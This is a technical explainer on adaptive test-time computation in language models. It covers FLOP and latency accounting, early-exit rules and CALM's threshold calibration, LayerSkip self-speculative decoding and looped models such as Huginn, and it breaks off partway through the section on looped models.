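# Adaptive test-time computation in language models: methods, costs and effect on capability growth

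## How a language model spends computation, and where the amount can vary

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Test-time compute is the computation used to run a trained model on a task. Most models spread it evenly over the tokens they process. Adaptive computation varies the amount with the input or the state of the work, so that a hard question, or a hard step in an answer, gets more than an easy one.

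*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the cumulative cost of running models is comparable to the cost of training them, and sometimes higher. Using more compute at test time can also improve answers, because a model that writes out its reasoning or makes several attempts can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. A deployed system can therefore improve without a new underlying model.

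Suppose a bakery's delivery note lists 17 crates of 24 rolls each, with 39 rolls damaged on arrival. An employee gives the note to a model and asks how many rolls the bakery can sell. The crates hold 17 × 24 = 408 rolls, and 408 − 39 = 369. A good reply would be "The bakery can sell 369 of the rolls." If we assume for simplicity that each digit is a separate token, this reply is 11 tokens long, including the full stop.

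### From the text so far to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through the network from input to output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the pass out in a few lines. It starts with a table lookup, the embedding, which replaces each token with a vector h, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to it:

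a = Attention(Norm(h)), and h becomes h + a

m = MLP(Norm(h)), and h becomes h + m

Norm rescales the vector. The MLP is a small feedforward network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns h into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token from this output distribution, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Because each layer only adds to h, applying the output matrix after an intermediate layer also gives a provisional prediction.

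Attention is the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens before it, and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. This is how information from "17", "24" and "39" in the delivery note can reach the position where "369" belongs. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one pass to the next, so the software stores them in the KV cache. The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a figure of 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model.

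A request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all prompt tokens in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

### Counting the operations

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2N FLOPs for each token, and most later work relies on this estimate. The factor of two is there because matrix multiplication uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition.

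A model with 2 billion parameters thus uses about 4 billion FLOPs per token, or about 4 trillion for a 1,000-token answer. The 11-token reply to the bakery takes 44 billion. A prompt token takes as much computation as an output token, so if the delivery note is 500 tokens long, reading it takes 2 trillion FLOPs, about 45 times as much as writing the reply.

The 2N estimate leaves out attention and the output matrix. Kaplan and colleagues add a term for attention, equal to 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the vector h. Suppose the 2-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and a width of 2,048. At a context of 1,000 tokens, attention adds 0.16 billion FLOPs per token, or 4%. The term grows with the context and equals 2N when the context is twelve times the width, here about 24,600 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also counts the output matrix, at 2 ×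 vocabulary × width. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, that adds another 0.52 billion FLOPs per token, or 13%, a share that becomes very small in large models.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, for which N should count only the parameters active for each token. Such a model contains many alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token, so 11 billion is the figure to double when estimating its computation per token.

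FLOPs are also a poor guide to latency, the time one request takes. During decode the chip has to read all the weights from memory for every new token, and Erdil's simplest model takes the time per token to be the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time. With round figures for a data-centre chip (3 trillion bytes read and 1,000 trillion FLOPs performed per second) and two bytes per parameter, the 2-billion-parameter model needs 1.3 milliseconds to read its weights and 0.004 milliseconds to calculate. The 1,000-token answer takes 1.3 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading. The chip could generate about 330 such answers in parallel in the same time, because each reading of the weights can be used for all of them. Throughput, the number of tokens the system processes per second across all requests, would rise from 750 to about 250,000 with no change in latency. This calculation leaves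 out the time needed to read the KV cache, which can exceed the time needed to read the weights when the context is long.

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, running on 64 of Google's chips. With a conversation of 1,920 tokens already cached, the model processed 64 new tokens from a user and generated a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds. When no user was waiting, processing many more requests together used 73% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. A method that halves the FLOPs may therefore help a single user only a little but help the operator of a busy service considerably.

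### Why "the" costs as much as a digit of the answer

The 2N estimate doesn't depend on which token the model is about to write, because every token goes through every layer. In the bakery's reply, "the" even takes slightly more computation than the digits, because it comes after them and has a longer cache to attend to, but the difference is less than a million operations out of over four billion.

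There is good evidence that running every layer is wasteful for some tokens. *Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* (Schuster, 2022) reports a test on a model with eight decoder layers, across summarization, translation and question answering. An oracle that stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's needed only 1.5 layers per token on average. A real system can't know the final prediction in advance, so this result shows the most that stopping early could save.

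The easy tokens tend to be function words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, read provisional predictions off every layer of several open models. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives nearer layer 20. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found a similar pattern in one answer by the 36-layer model GPT-OSS-120B. The words "and" and "is" settled in fairly shallow layers, while tokens that followed an equals sign settled only in deep ones.

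Gupta and colleagues also found that the first layers predict very common tokens almost by default. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of first-layer predictions, and later layers overturned almost 80% of those. An early "the" that proves right may therefore be a default guess that happened to be correct. Tokens also don't settle early in every model. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) found that they settled in late layers in most of the six open models it examined.

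Language models do not seem to use more of their layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influenced later computation in Llama 3.1 models, and found that the depth of that influence did not change with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or the number of steps in a factual question. The second half of the layers mostly refined the current prediction. So an ordinary transformer may reach some predictions sooner than others, but it cannot give a hard problem extra depth unless its designers add a way to do so.

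Meituan, a Chinese technology company, has varied the computation per token on a large scale. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model of 560 billion parameters in which some experts return their input unchanged. A token takes less computation when the router sends it to several of these experts. The active parameters range from 18.6 to 31.3 billion per token, which corresponds to roughly 37 to 63 billion FLOPs. After training, articles and punctuation received little computation in the first layer, as expected, but so did numbers.

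### Four quantities that can vary

The bakery's question leaves four places where a designer or user can spend more or less.

The number of layers run per token is the most local of them. If the 40-layer model stops after layer 10 when it writes "the" (an early exit), that token takes about 1 billion FLOPs instead of 4 billion. If it runs its middle 20 layers twice when it writes a digit, as a looped model does, the digit takes about 6 billion. Reusing layers saves memory, but applying one block r times takes as many FLOPs as applying r different blocks, as Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) point out in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*.

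Reasoning tokens are text a model writes to work out a problem before it answers. To calculate 17 × 24 − 39, it could write "17 × 24 = 408" and then "408 − 39 = 369", so that each forward pass has one small step to do and can read the earlier results from the cache. The computation used is proportional to the length of the text. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning, and the mean response length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. By the 2N rule, that saves about 6 trillion FLOPs per response. Chen and colleagues found that longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy across eight model variants and four benchmarks. This does not show that the extra length reduced accuracy, because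 harder questions also tend to draw longer responses.

A system can also make several attempts at the question. Suppose one attempt gives the right answer, 369, with probability 0.6 (its pass rate). At least one of five independent attempts is then right with probability 0.99, but a verifier (a program or model that checks answers) has to pick it out. Without a verifier, the system can take a vote, and a majority of the five is right with probability 0.68. Both figures assume independence, but attempts can share a mistake and agree on it, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists as the usual way that voting fails.

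The remaining quantity is the computation done before the question arrives, which is called offline. Computation done after it arrives is called online. (Pope and colleagues use "offline" differently, for bulk work with no latency target.) The delivery note is available in the morning and the employee asks about it in the afternoon, so the system has time to work on the note first. At its simplest, this means processing the note once and keeping its KV cache. Later questions about the note then skip that part of prefill, which can cut the cost per token by up to about 90%, according to *Tutti* (2026). The system could also have the model work out in advance that 369 rolls are fit for sale, but this helps only if someone asks a question that needs that number. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) tested this kind of preparation and found it most effective when the context makes the question predictable.

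The online quantities multiply. Leaving the prompt aside,

online FLOPs ≈ 2N × share of layers run × tokens per attempt × attempts

and a share above one stands for repeated layers. Five attempts of 1,000 tokens, each token using half the layers, cost the 2-billion-parameter model 10 trillion FLOPs. Savings on different factors can therefore combine. *DiffAdapt* (2025), a method that shortens reasoning according to difficulty, draws the same line between lowering the cost of each token and writing fewer of them.

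### Cheaper answers and better answers

Work on adaptive computation aims either to keep the same quality with less computation or to get better quality with more. Schuster's system had the first aim. It kept the full model's performance while using a third to a half of the layers on average, and nobody expected it to beat the full model. The bakery's system has the second aim when it makes five attempts instead of one. A result of one kind is not evidence for the other. For example, a model that can skip half its layers without losing quality would not necessarily improve if it ran them twice.

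Redistribution lies between the two. It keeps total computation fixed and improves quality by using more of it where it helps. The LongCat-Flash team compared a model that always activated 6 billion parameters with one that activated between 4.2 and 7.0 billion, using the same average computation. The variable model had lower loss on held-out text.

Whether a method preserves quality depends on how quality is measured. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the negative average log-probability the model gave to the actual tokens. A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and a perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Accuracy can fall sharply while perplexity barely changes. Suppose a method that uses less computation leaves the probabilities of ten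 of the 11 tokens in the bakery's reply unchanged but lowers the probability of the digit 6 from 0.9 to 0.3. Perplexity on that sentence rises by about a tenth, while the chance of a correct answer falls by two thirds. A claim of "no loss in quality" based on perplexity alone is therefore worth checking wherever the answer depends on a few tokens.

Distillation also reduces the computation needed for an answer. Developers train a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For example, Chen and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The student uses less computation than the teacher on every token, easy or hard, so distillation by itself is not adaptive. But if the teacher reasons at length and the student trains on that reasoning, the student can gain the benefit of the teacher's extra test-time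 computation.

Savings can also improve results. If an early exit halves the cost of an attempt, the bakery can keep the money or spend it on a second attempt. The second attempt raises what the model achieves on a fixed budget, even if the early exit adds nothing to what the model can do at full cost.

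## Stopping at an early layer: choosing and calibrating the exit rule

An early exit does no harm if the skipped layers would not have changed the predicted token. The exit rule is the test the system uses to judge this without running those layers. Most exit rules calculate a confidence score at an intermediate layer and stop when the score passes a threshold. A good score is reliable and takes little compute. The threshold determines how much quality the system trades for speed.

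### From photographs to sentences

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) tested early exit on image-classification networks. It added small classifiers (side branches) at one or two intermediate points and trained all the exits together. At each branch, the software calculates the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when one category holds nearly all of the probability. If the entropy is below the branch's threshold, the network returns that branch's answer and skips the remaining layers. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of the images exited at the branch, and the average image took about a fifth of the time with no loss of accuracy. On a 110-layer ResNet with colour photographs, 41% exited at the first branch, the network ran 1.9 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. These timings are for images processed one at a time;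 in a batch, images that exit early have to wait for the rest.

Exiting early is harder with text because later tokens attend to earlier ones at every layer. If "the" stops after layer 10 of 40, its keys and values for layers 11 to 40 are never computed, so they are missing from the KV cache when the next token reaches those layers. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, filled these gaps by copying the token's last computed vector to every skipped layer and applying that layer's key and value matrices to it. They used translation models whose decoder, the part that writes the translation, has six blocks, each with an output classifier.

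Filling in the missing keys and values takes extra compute. By their count, running a block of their smaller model takes about 28d² FLOPs per token, where d is the width, and computing only its keys and values takes 4d², so a skipped block still needs about a seventh of the compute of a full one. In the 40-layer example model, the fraction is about a sixth if its layers have the usual proportions. An exit after layer 10 then takes about 1.5 billion FLOPs, including the 1 billion for the first ten layers.

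Elbayad and colleagues trained a small classifier to give the probability of stopping after each block. Its target for each training token was the lowest block that already ranked the correct word first. On a German–English task with 160,000 training sentences, the best version roughly matched the six-block decoder while using an average of 1.42 blocks per token, 76% fewer. On an English–French task with 35.5 million sentences, matching the full decoder took an average of 2.40 blocks per token.

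### The exit rule in CALM

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, kept this basic design and added a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the quality of the whole output within a stated limit. Their system, CALM, uses T5, a Google model with eight encoder and eight decoder layers. They fine-tuned it with a prediction loss at every decoder layer, with more weight on the higher layers, so that the output matrix could make predictions from the intermediate vectors. After each layer, the system calculates a confidence c between 0 and 1 and stops if c is at least the threshold λ. They compared three ways of calculating c.

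The softmax measure is the gap between the two largest probabilities in the layer's provisional prediction. If "the" has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.04, the confidence is 0.86. This measure is the most direct and requires the most computation. In the 40-layer example model, applying the output matrix once takes as much computation as running five layers, so checking after each of the first ten layers would take more than running the entire model.

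Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the hidden-state vectors before and after the latest layer. A value near 1 means the layer hardly changed the vector's direction. The measure needs no training and almost no computation, but a stable vector is only an indirect sign that the prediction is final.

The third measure is a trained classifier, a single linear layer that takes the current vector as input and predicts whether the top-ranked token already matches the final layer's. Schuster and colleagues froze the rest of the model while training the classifier, so this training could not affect the model's predictions. The classifier adds only d + 1 parameters, which all layers share.

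Like the Depth-Adaptive Transformer, CALM fills the cache by copying the exit layer's vector to the skipped layers. Schuster and colleagues measured how much this lowers output quality in the oracle test described earlier, where copied vectors were the only possible source of error. On news summaries, the model scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. The score dropped to 23.02 when they copied the exit layer's finished keys and values instead of its vector. Each layer needs keys and values made with its own matrices, but the chip can compute them for all the skipped layers in parallel because they start from the same vector.

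An error early in an answer also does more damage than a late one, because more text depends on it. Schuster and colleagues confirmed this by replacing single tokens at different positions. They therefore let the threshold fall as the answer gets longer:

threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 × exp(−τ × t/N)

Here N is the maximum length and τ sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8, τ = 4 and N = 100, the threshold starts at 0.82, reaches 0.76 by token 25 and ends at 0.72. This small decrease gave finer control than a constant threshold, which could reduce similarity to the full model's text by more than ten points when lowered by one small step.

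### From a limit on the answer to a threshold for each token

A user cares about whole answers, whereas the exit rule acts on single tokens. CALM connects them by trial. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable average difference between the early-exit answer and the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user also chooses ε, the acceptable probability that the calibration itself goes wrong. The procedure is then:

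1. Collect n prompts of the kind the system will receive, and record the full model's answer to each.
2. List the candidate thresholds in descending order.
3. At the highest threshold, generate all n answers with early exit and calculate their average difference from the full answers, Ê.
4. Calculate p = exp(−2n × (max(0, δ − Ê))²). This is an upper limit on the probability of getting an average as low as Ê by luck if the true average exceeds δ.
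5. If p ≤ ε, accept the threshold and test the next one down. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold accepted. If none passes, run all the layers.

Testing the thresholds in order keeps the overall probability of error at ε. Twenty separate tests would give twenty chances to accept a bad threshold by luck, but this procedure stops at the first failure, so it can go wrong only by passing the first bad threshold it meets. The guarantee holds even if lower thresholds don't always do worse, though the search may then stop too soon.

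Suppose the bakery's software supplier calibrates the 40-layer model on 500 past questions, with δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05. The numbers are invented, except for p, which is calculated from the formula.

| Threshold | Average difference | p | Decision | Layers per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | accept | 33 |
| 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.002 | accept | 29 |
| 0.85 | 0.034 | 0.013 | accept | 25 |
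| 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.039 | accept | 22 |
| 0.75 | 0.052 | 0.100 | stop | 20 |

The system uses a threshold of 0.80. At 0.75 the measured difference was only about half the limit, but 500 questions are too few to rule out chance at the chosen significance level. If 2,000 questions had given the same average, p would have been about 0.0001 and the search would have continued to lower thresholds. With 100 questions, no threshold could pass, because even perfect agreement gives p = 0.14. In practice, Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound, which needs fewer prompts.

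The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of calibration prompts, the expected difference from the full model's answer on a new prompt is at most δ. Because this limit applies to the average, some answers may differ completely from the full model's as long as enough others match. The average itself can also exceed δ for some choices of calibration prompts, with probability at most 5% when ε = 0.05.

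The guarantee assumes that the calibration prompts and the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the difference measure has a fixed range. It is useful only if that measure captures the errors that matter. Suppose the bakery's system scores two replies by the tokens they share, and early exit turns "369" into "339". Ten of the 11 tokens still match, so the difference is 0.09. Every reply could contain a wrong number and the guarantee with δ = 0.10 would still hold. The supplier can avoid this by choosing a different measure, such as one that equals 1 if the number differs and 0 if it does not.

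A second version, for users who have reference answers, limits how much worse the early-exit system does against those references than the full model. It therefore allows answers that differ from the full model's but are equally good. This version is cautious because it counts the prompts on which early exit did worse without offsetting them with those on which it did better.

### What CALM saved

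Schuster and colleagues tested the system on news summaries of about 82 tokens, English–French translations of about 39 tokens, and answers of about 5 tokens extracted from Wikipedia passages. The table gives the number of decoder layers used per token, out of eight, and the speed-up over the full model when δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05.

| Confidence measure | Summaries | Translation | Question answering |
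|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gap | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| Saturation | 8.00 layers, 1.00× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 2.00 layers, 1.68× |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 layers, 1.42× | 5.50 layers, 2.05× | 2.59 layers, 1.10× |

The softmax gap uses the fewest layers but doesn't reduce the arithmetic on longer outputs. On summaries it more than doubled the decoder's FLOPs, because each check scores the whole vocabulary. The system still ran faster, since the next layer could start during the check. The classifier used considerably more layers but achieved almost the same speed-up on summaries and translations. Saturation saved nothing on either task at this limit.

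A looser limit saves more computation. With reference answers and δ = 0.05, exiting based on the softmax gap used an average of 1.73 layers per token on summaries and ran 3.5 times as fast. Across repeated random splits of the data, measured quality stayed within the limit, often by a wide margin. All timings are for one request at a time.

### One threshold for arithmetic, another for Chinese

The assumption that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts matters a great deal in practice. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) calibrated a separate exit threshold for each of seven kinds of request. He added a small trained matrix (a readout) to a frozen 28-layer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The readout translates the vector at layer 14 into a form the output matrix can use, and a token exits if the readout's top probability exceeds the threshold. An early token counts as acceptable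 if it is in the full model's nucleus, the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Kaplan set each threshold at the lowest value that made 90% of early tokens acceptable.

The thresholds were 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.70 for customer-service replies, 0.89 for English explanations and 0.98 for Chinese explanations. If the type of request isn't known in advance, the system has to use 0.98 for everything, and only 50% of arithmetic tokens exit early, compared with 96% at 0.30. Using 0.30 for everything would be worse, because the system would accept many bad tokens in Chinese.

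Kaplan also checked the final answers to 60 arithmetic problems. Three models each solved all 60 when they ran all their layers, but only 10 to 28 with early exit, in the configuration that had scored best on acceptable tokens. Small chances of error per token add up, so if each of 50 tokens has a 2% chance of spoiling the answer, only 36% of answers will be correct. CALM's calibration avoids part of this problem because it compares complete answers, but it would still need a measure that detects a wrong digit.

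### Skipped layers and saved time

A high exit rate doesn't necessarily mean a large speedup. *TIDE* (2026), which adds exits to two 8-billion-parameter models after training, reports that 99% of generated tokens exited early but throughput rose by at most 8.1%. The exit rate is the share of tokens that exit before the last layer, whether they skip one layer or half of them.

The cache is a large part of the problem. Yoo, Malla and Choi (2026), in *ADEPT*, name the missing keys and values as the bottleneck that limits the benefit of early exit. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compared four ways of dealing with them on Llama 3.2 1B:

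- The software can save the vector at the exit and run the skipped layers later, when another token needs them. This gives exact keys and values but loses much of the saving.
- It can copy the vector upwards, as CALM does.
- It can hide the token from the layers it skipped. To make up for the lost information, the model then has to run more layers on other tokens.
- It can require each token to exit no later than the one before, so that no gaps arise. This had the lowest latency of the four, at the price of giving up many exits.

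Shen and Zou's own method keeps a compressed copy of every layer, with weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16. When a token exits, it continues through the compressed copies, which fill the cache. The exit rule is a saturation test. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, generation ran 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast.

Most of that gain seems to come from the compression. Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at 25 tokens per second. With early exit and compressed copies, it solved 74.4% at 45 tokens per second. The fully compressed model, with no exit rule, solved 69.8% at 47.5 tokens per second. With a better compression method, the early-exit version solved 77.3% and the fully compressed model 76.2%, and the fully compressed model was again slightly faster. Here the exit rule mainly selects which tokens get full precision in the later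 layers.

### Checking whether a model can exit early

CALM used T5, an earlier-generation model, and trained it at every exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models can exit early without such training, and proposed a score and a direct test.

The early-exit adaptability score combines the computation saved by an exit with the closeness of its prediction to the final one. For an exit after layer ℓ of L, the share of layers skipped is w = (L − ℓ)/L. The closeness S is the cosine similarity between the scores that layers ℓ and L give to the vocabulary, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The exit's own score is

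A = S^α × w^(1−α)

where α sets the relative weight of the two, and the model's score is the average of A over all layers but the last. For example, an exit after layer 10 of 40 skips 75% of the layers. If S is 0.6 and α is one half, A = √(0.6 × 0.75) = 0.67.

The scores fall in a narrow range, so a score of 0.5 is not evidence that a model can skip half its layers. With α at one half and 40 layers, a model would score 0.67 if its first layer already predicted exactly what the last one does, and 0.47 if its intermediate predictions bore no relation to the final one (a cosine of zero, rescaled to 0.5).

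The direct test is an oracle, which anyone with access to a model's weights can repeat on their own prompts:

1. For each new token, run the full model and keep the vector from every layer.
2. Apply the output matrix to each vector to get that layer's scores for the vocabulary.
3. Find the earliest layer whose scores have a cosine similarity of at least some threshold with the final layer's.
4. Output that layer's top token, record the number of layers above it, and continue from the extended text.
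5. Repeat with different thresholds, and report the largest share of layers skipped that keeps accuracy within five percentage points of the full model's.

The test runs every layer, so it saves no time itself. It estimates what a real system could save with an almost perfect exit rule and no gaps in the cache. Wei and colleagues used 100 prompts from each dataset, so five percentage points correspond to five questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

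| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Even the best result, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, is far below what CALM achieved on T5. Llama2-7B could skip about one and a half of its 32 layers on MMLU, and Llama3-8B almost none. Without extra training, early exit based on this kind of similarity saves little computation on these models.

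The oracle requires a layer to reproduce the final layer's scores for the whole vocabulary, but a system that always takes the most likely token needs only the top one. An oracle that exited as soon as the top token matched would lose no accuracy and could skip more layers. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) measured this on one programming prompt with the original Llama 7B. The tokens needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, which would allow a saving of up to 26%. A real exit rule would have trouble achieving that saving because early predictions can be unstable. For one token, the model ranked "range" first at layer 7, switched to another token between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

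### Why longer training leaves less room

Wei and colleagues attribute part of the decline to longer pretraining. They examined published versions of Pythia-12B from throughout its training. In the early versions, similarity to the final layer rose steadily from layer to layer. In the last version, it stayed low through the middle of the network and rose only near the end. In their explanation, the middle layers come to specialize in intermediate work, while the last layers turn the result into a prediction.

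Elhoushi and colleagues found the same effect in a more controlled experiment, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different amounts of text. With more text, the perplexity of the last layer's predictions fell, but that of the middle layer's rose sharply. Among finished models, the middle layer's perplexity on Wikipedia was 1,900 for Llama 2 7B and about 110,000 for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on far more text.

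Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with the instruction-tuned version and found that the tuned version's predictions began to match its final one at later layers than the base version's did. They point out that this tuning optimizes only the final output and doesn't train the earlier layers to match it.

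The decline is not uniform. Across three generations of Qwen models of similar size, the adaptability score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 and then to 0.51. Wei and colleagues also found more potential for early exit in larger models than in smaller ones, and in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models. They consider early exit still promising for dense models above 20 billion parameters. However, the highest score in their list belongs to a mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B.

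More importantly, the oracle test leaves out models that developers have trained for early exit. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their own results Llama3-8B's score rises from 0.46 as released to 0.54 after the LayerSkip training described below. Even in an unmodified model, a poor prediction at a middle layer may mean only that the output matrix can't decode that layer's vector. Qwen2.5-7B has one of the lower scores, 0.41, yet Kaplan's readouts produced usable exits on the same family of models, at least when judged by whether the tokens were acceptable.

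### Training the early layers to predict

LayerSkip changes the training in two ways. The first is layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model relies less on the later ones. The probability of skipping layer l of L, counting from zero, is

p_max × (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

which is zero for the first layer and p_max for the last. In a 32-layer model with p_max = 0.1, training skips a layer near the middle about 4% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. The second change is a prediction loss at intermediate layers, with larger weights for later ones. All the layers share the model's own output matrix. Applying this loss at every layer on every step slowed training and hurt the final output, so Elhoushi and colleagues applied it to a changing subset of layers.

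They continued training Llama 2 7B in this way on 52 billion tokens. Perplexity fell from 1,900 to 8.1 at the middle layer and stayed at 4.3 at the last layer. On yes/no questions, the middle layer's accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, close to the full model's 78%. Open-ended questions were much harder. The middle layer answered 4% correctly, up from almost none, compared with 23% for the full model. One reason is that a yes/no answer takes a single token, whereas errors can accumulate over a longer answer.

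### Drafting with early layers, checking with the rest

Because early exits still made so many mistakes, Elhoushi and colleagues used the early layers only to write a draft, which the remaining layers then check. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which a small model normally proposes several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single pass. Since LayerSkip uses one model for both jobs, the method is self-speculative. It works in rounds:

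1. Generate several draft tokens one after another, using only the first E layers and the output matrix.
2. Run the remaining layers on all the drafted positions in parallel, continuing from the vectors that the first E layers have already computed.
3. Compare the full model's choice at each position with the draft. Keep the draft up to the first disagreement, put the full model's token there, and start the next round.

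This also solves the problem of the missing keys and values, because every token kept in the text has gone through every layer. If the system always picks the most likely token, its output matches the full model's, apart from rounding errors.

The method saves time by reading the weights less often, although it doesn't reduce arithmetic. Suppose the 40-layer model drafts six tokens with its first 10 layers, and the check accepts four and corrects the fifth. Drafting takes 6 × 10 = 60 layer computations and checking takes 6 × 30 = 180, for a total of 240. Ordinary decoding would need 200 to produce the same five tokens. Drafting reads the weights of 10 layers six times, and the check reads the weights of the other 30 once, which makes 90 layer readings instead of 200. Every draft token also needs the output matrix, which is as large as five layers. Including it reduces the advantage in reading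 to about 1.8 times. The method speeds up decoding for a single user, because reading the weights takes most of the time, but it would slow down a busy service that has reached the limit of its chips' arithmetic.

Elhoushi and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.34 to 2.16 times. On news summaries, Llama 2 7B drafted 12 tokens at a time with its first 8 layers. 69% of the drafted tokens passed the check, and generation ran 1.86 times as fast with almost the same summary score. Using only the first 8 layers, without the check, cut that score from 0.079 to 0.012.

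The best exit for drafting may be early. On a task that turns spoken-style requests into structured commands, a 24-layer model ran 1.24 times as fast when it drafted with 18 layers, and 98.9% of its drafts were accepted. With 6 layers, only 76% were accepted, but the model ran 2.0 times as fast because each draft took much less computation.

The check reproduces the retrained model's output, which may be worse than the original model's. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 60.5% after LayerSkip training, even with all its layers running. Llama 2 7B's fell less, from 46.0% to 43.1%. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that the very high perplexity of Llama 3's middle layers makes them harder to correct afterwards, and that using the method from the start of pretraining might work better. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports that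 versions of Google's Gemma with repeated layers also lost accuracy after training for early exit, by about three points at their final output.

Kaplan's readouts avoid this loss because they leave the model's weights unchanged. They could also produce the drafts in a self-speculative system. The model's remaining layers would then correct the wrong digits that hurt his arithmetic results, but the system would no longer save FLOPs.

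## Training a model to repeat its layers and decide when to stop

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. Training can make the block's output usable after different numbers of repetitions, whereas the middle layers of an ordinary model rarely produce usable output. The model can then stop early on easy tokens and repeat the block more on hard ones, for a total depth greater than its number of distinct layers. Repetition also increases the computation needed for training, and adding parameters might be a better use of that computation.

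### One block, applied r times

The forward pass has three stages. A few opening layers prepare the token's vector, a shared block processes it r times, and a few closing layers turn the result into a prediction. Suppose the shared block is the middle 20 layers of the 40-layer example model. With three loops, a token goes through 80 layers and takes about 8 billion FLOPs, twice as many as with one loop. The number of parameters stays the same.

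Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two opening layers (P), a shared block of four (R) and two closing layers (C). For input tokens x, it calculates:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r

output probabilities = C(sᵣ)

The block receives e on every loop because the repetition would be unstable if it received e only at the start. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which also needs the problem's data at every step. During training, the block starts from a random state so that it learns to reach the same final state from any starting point.

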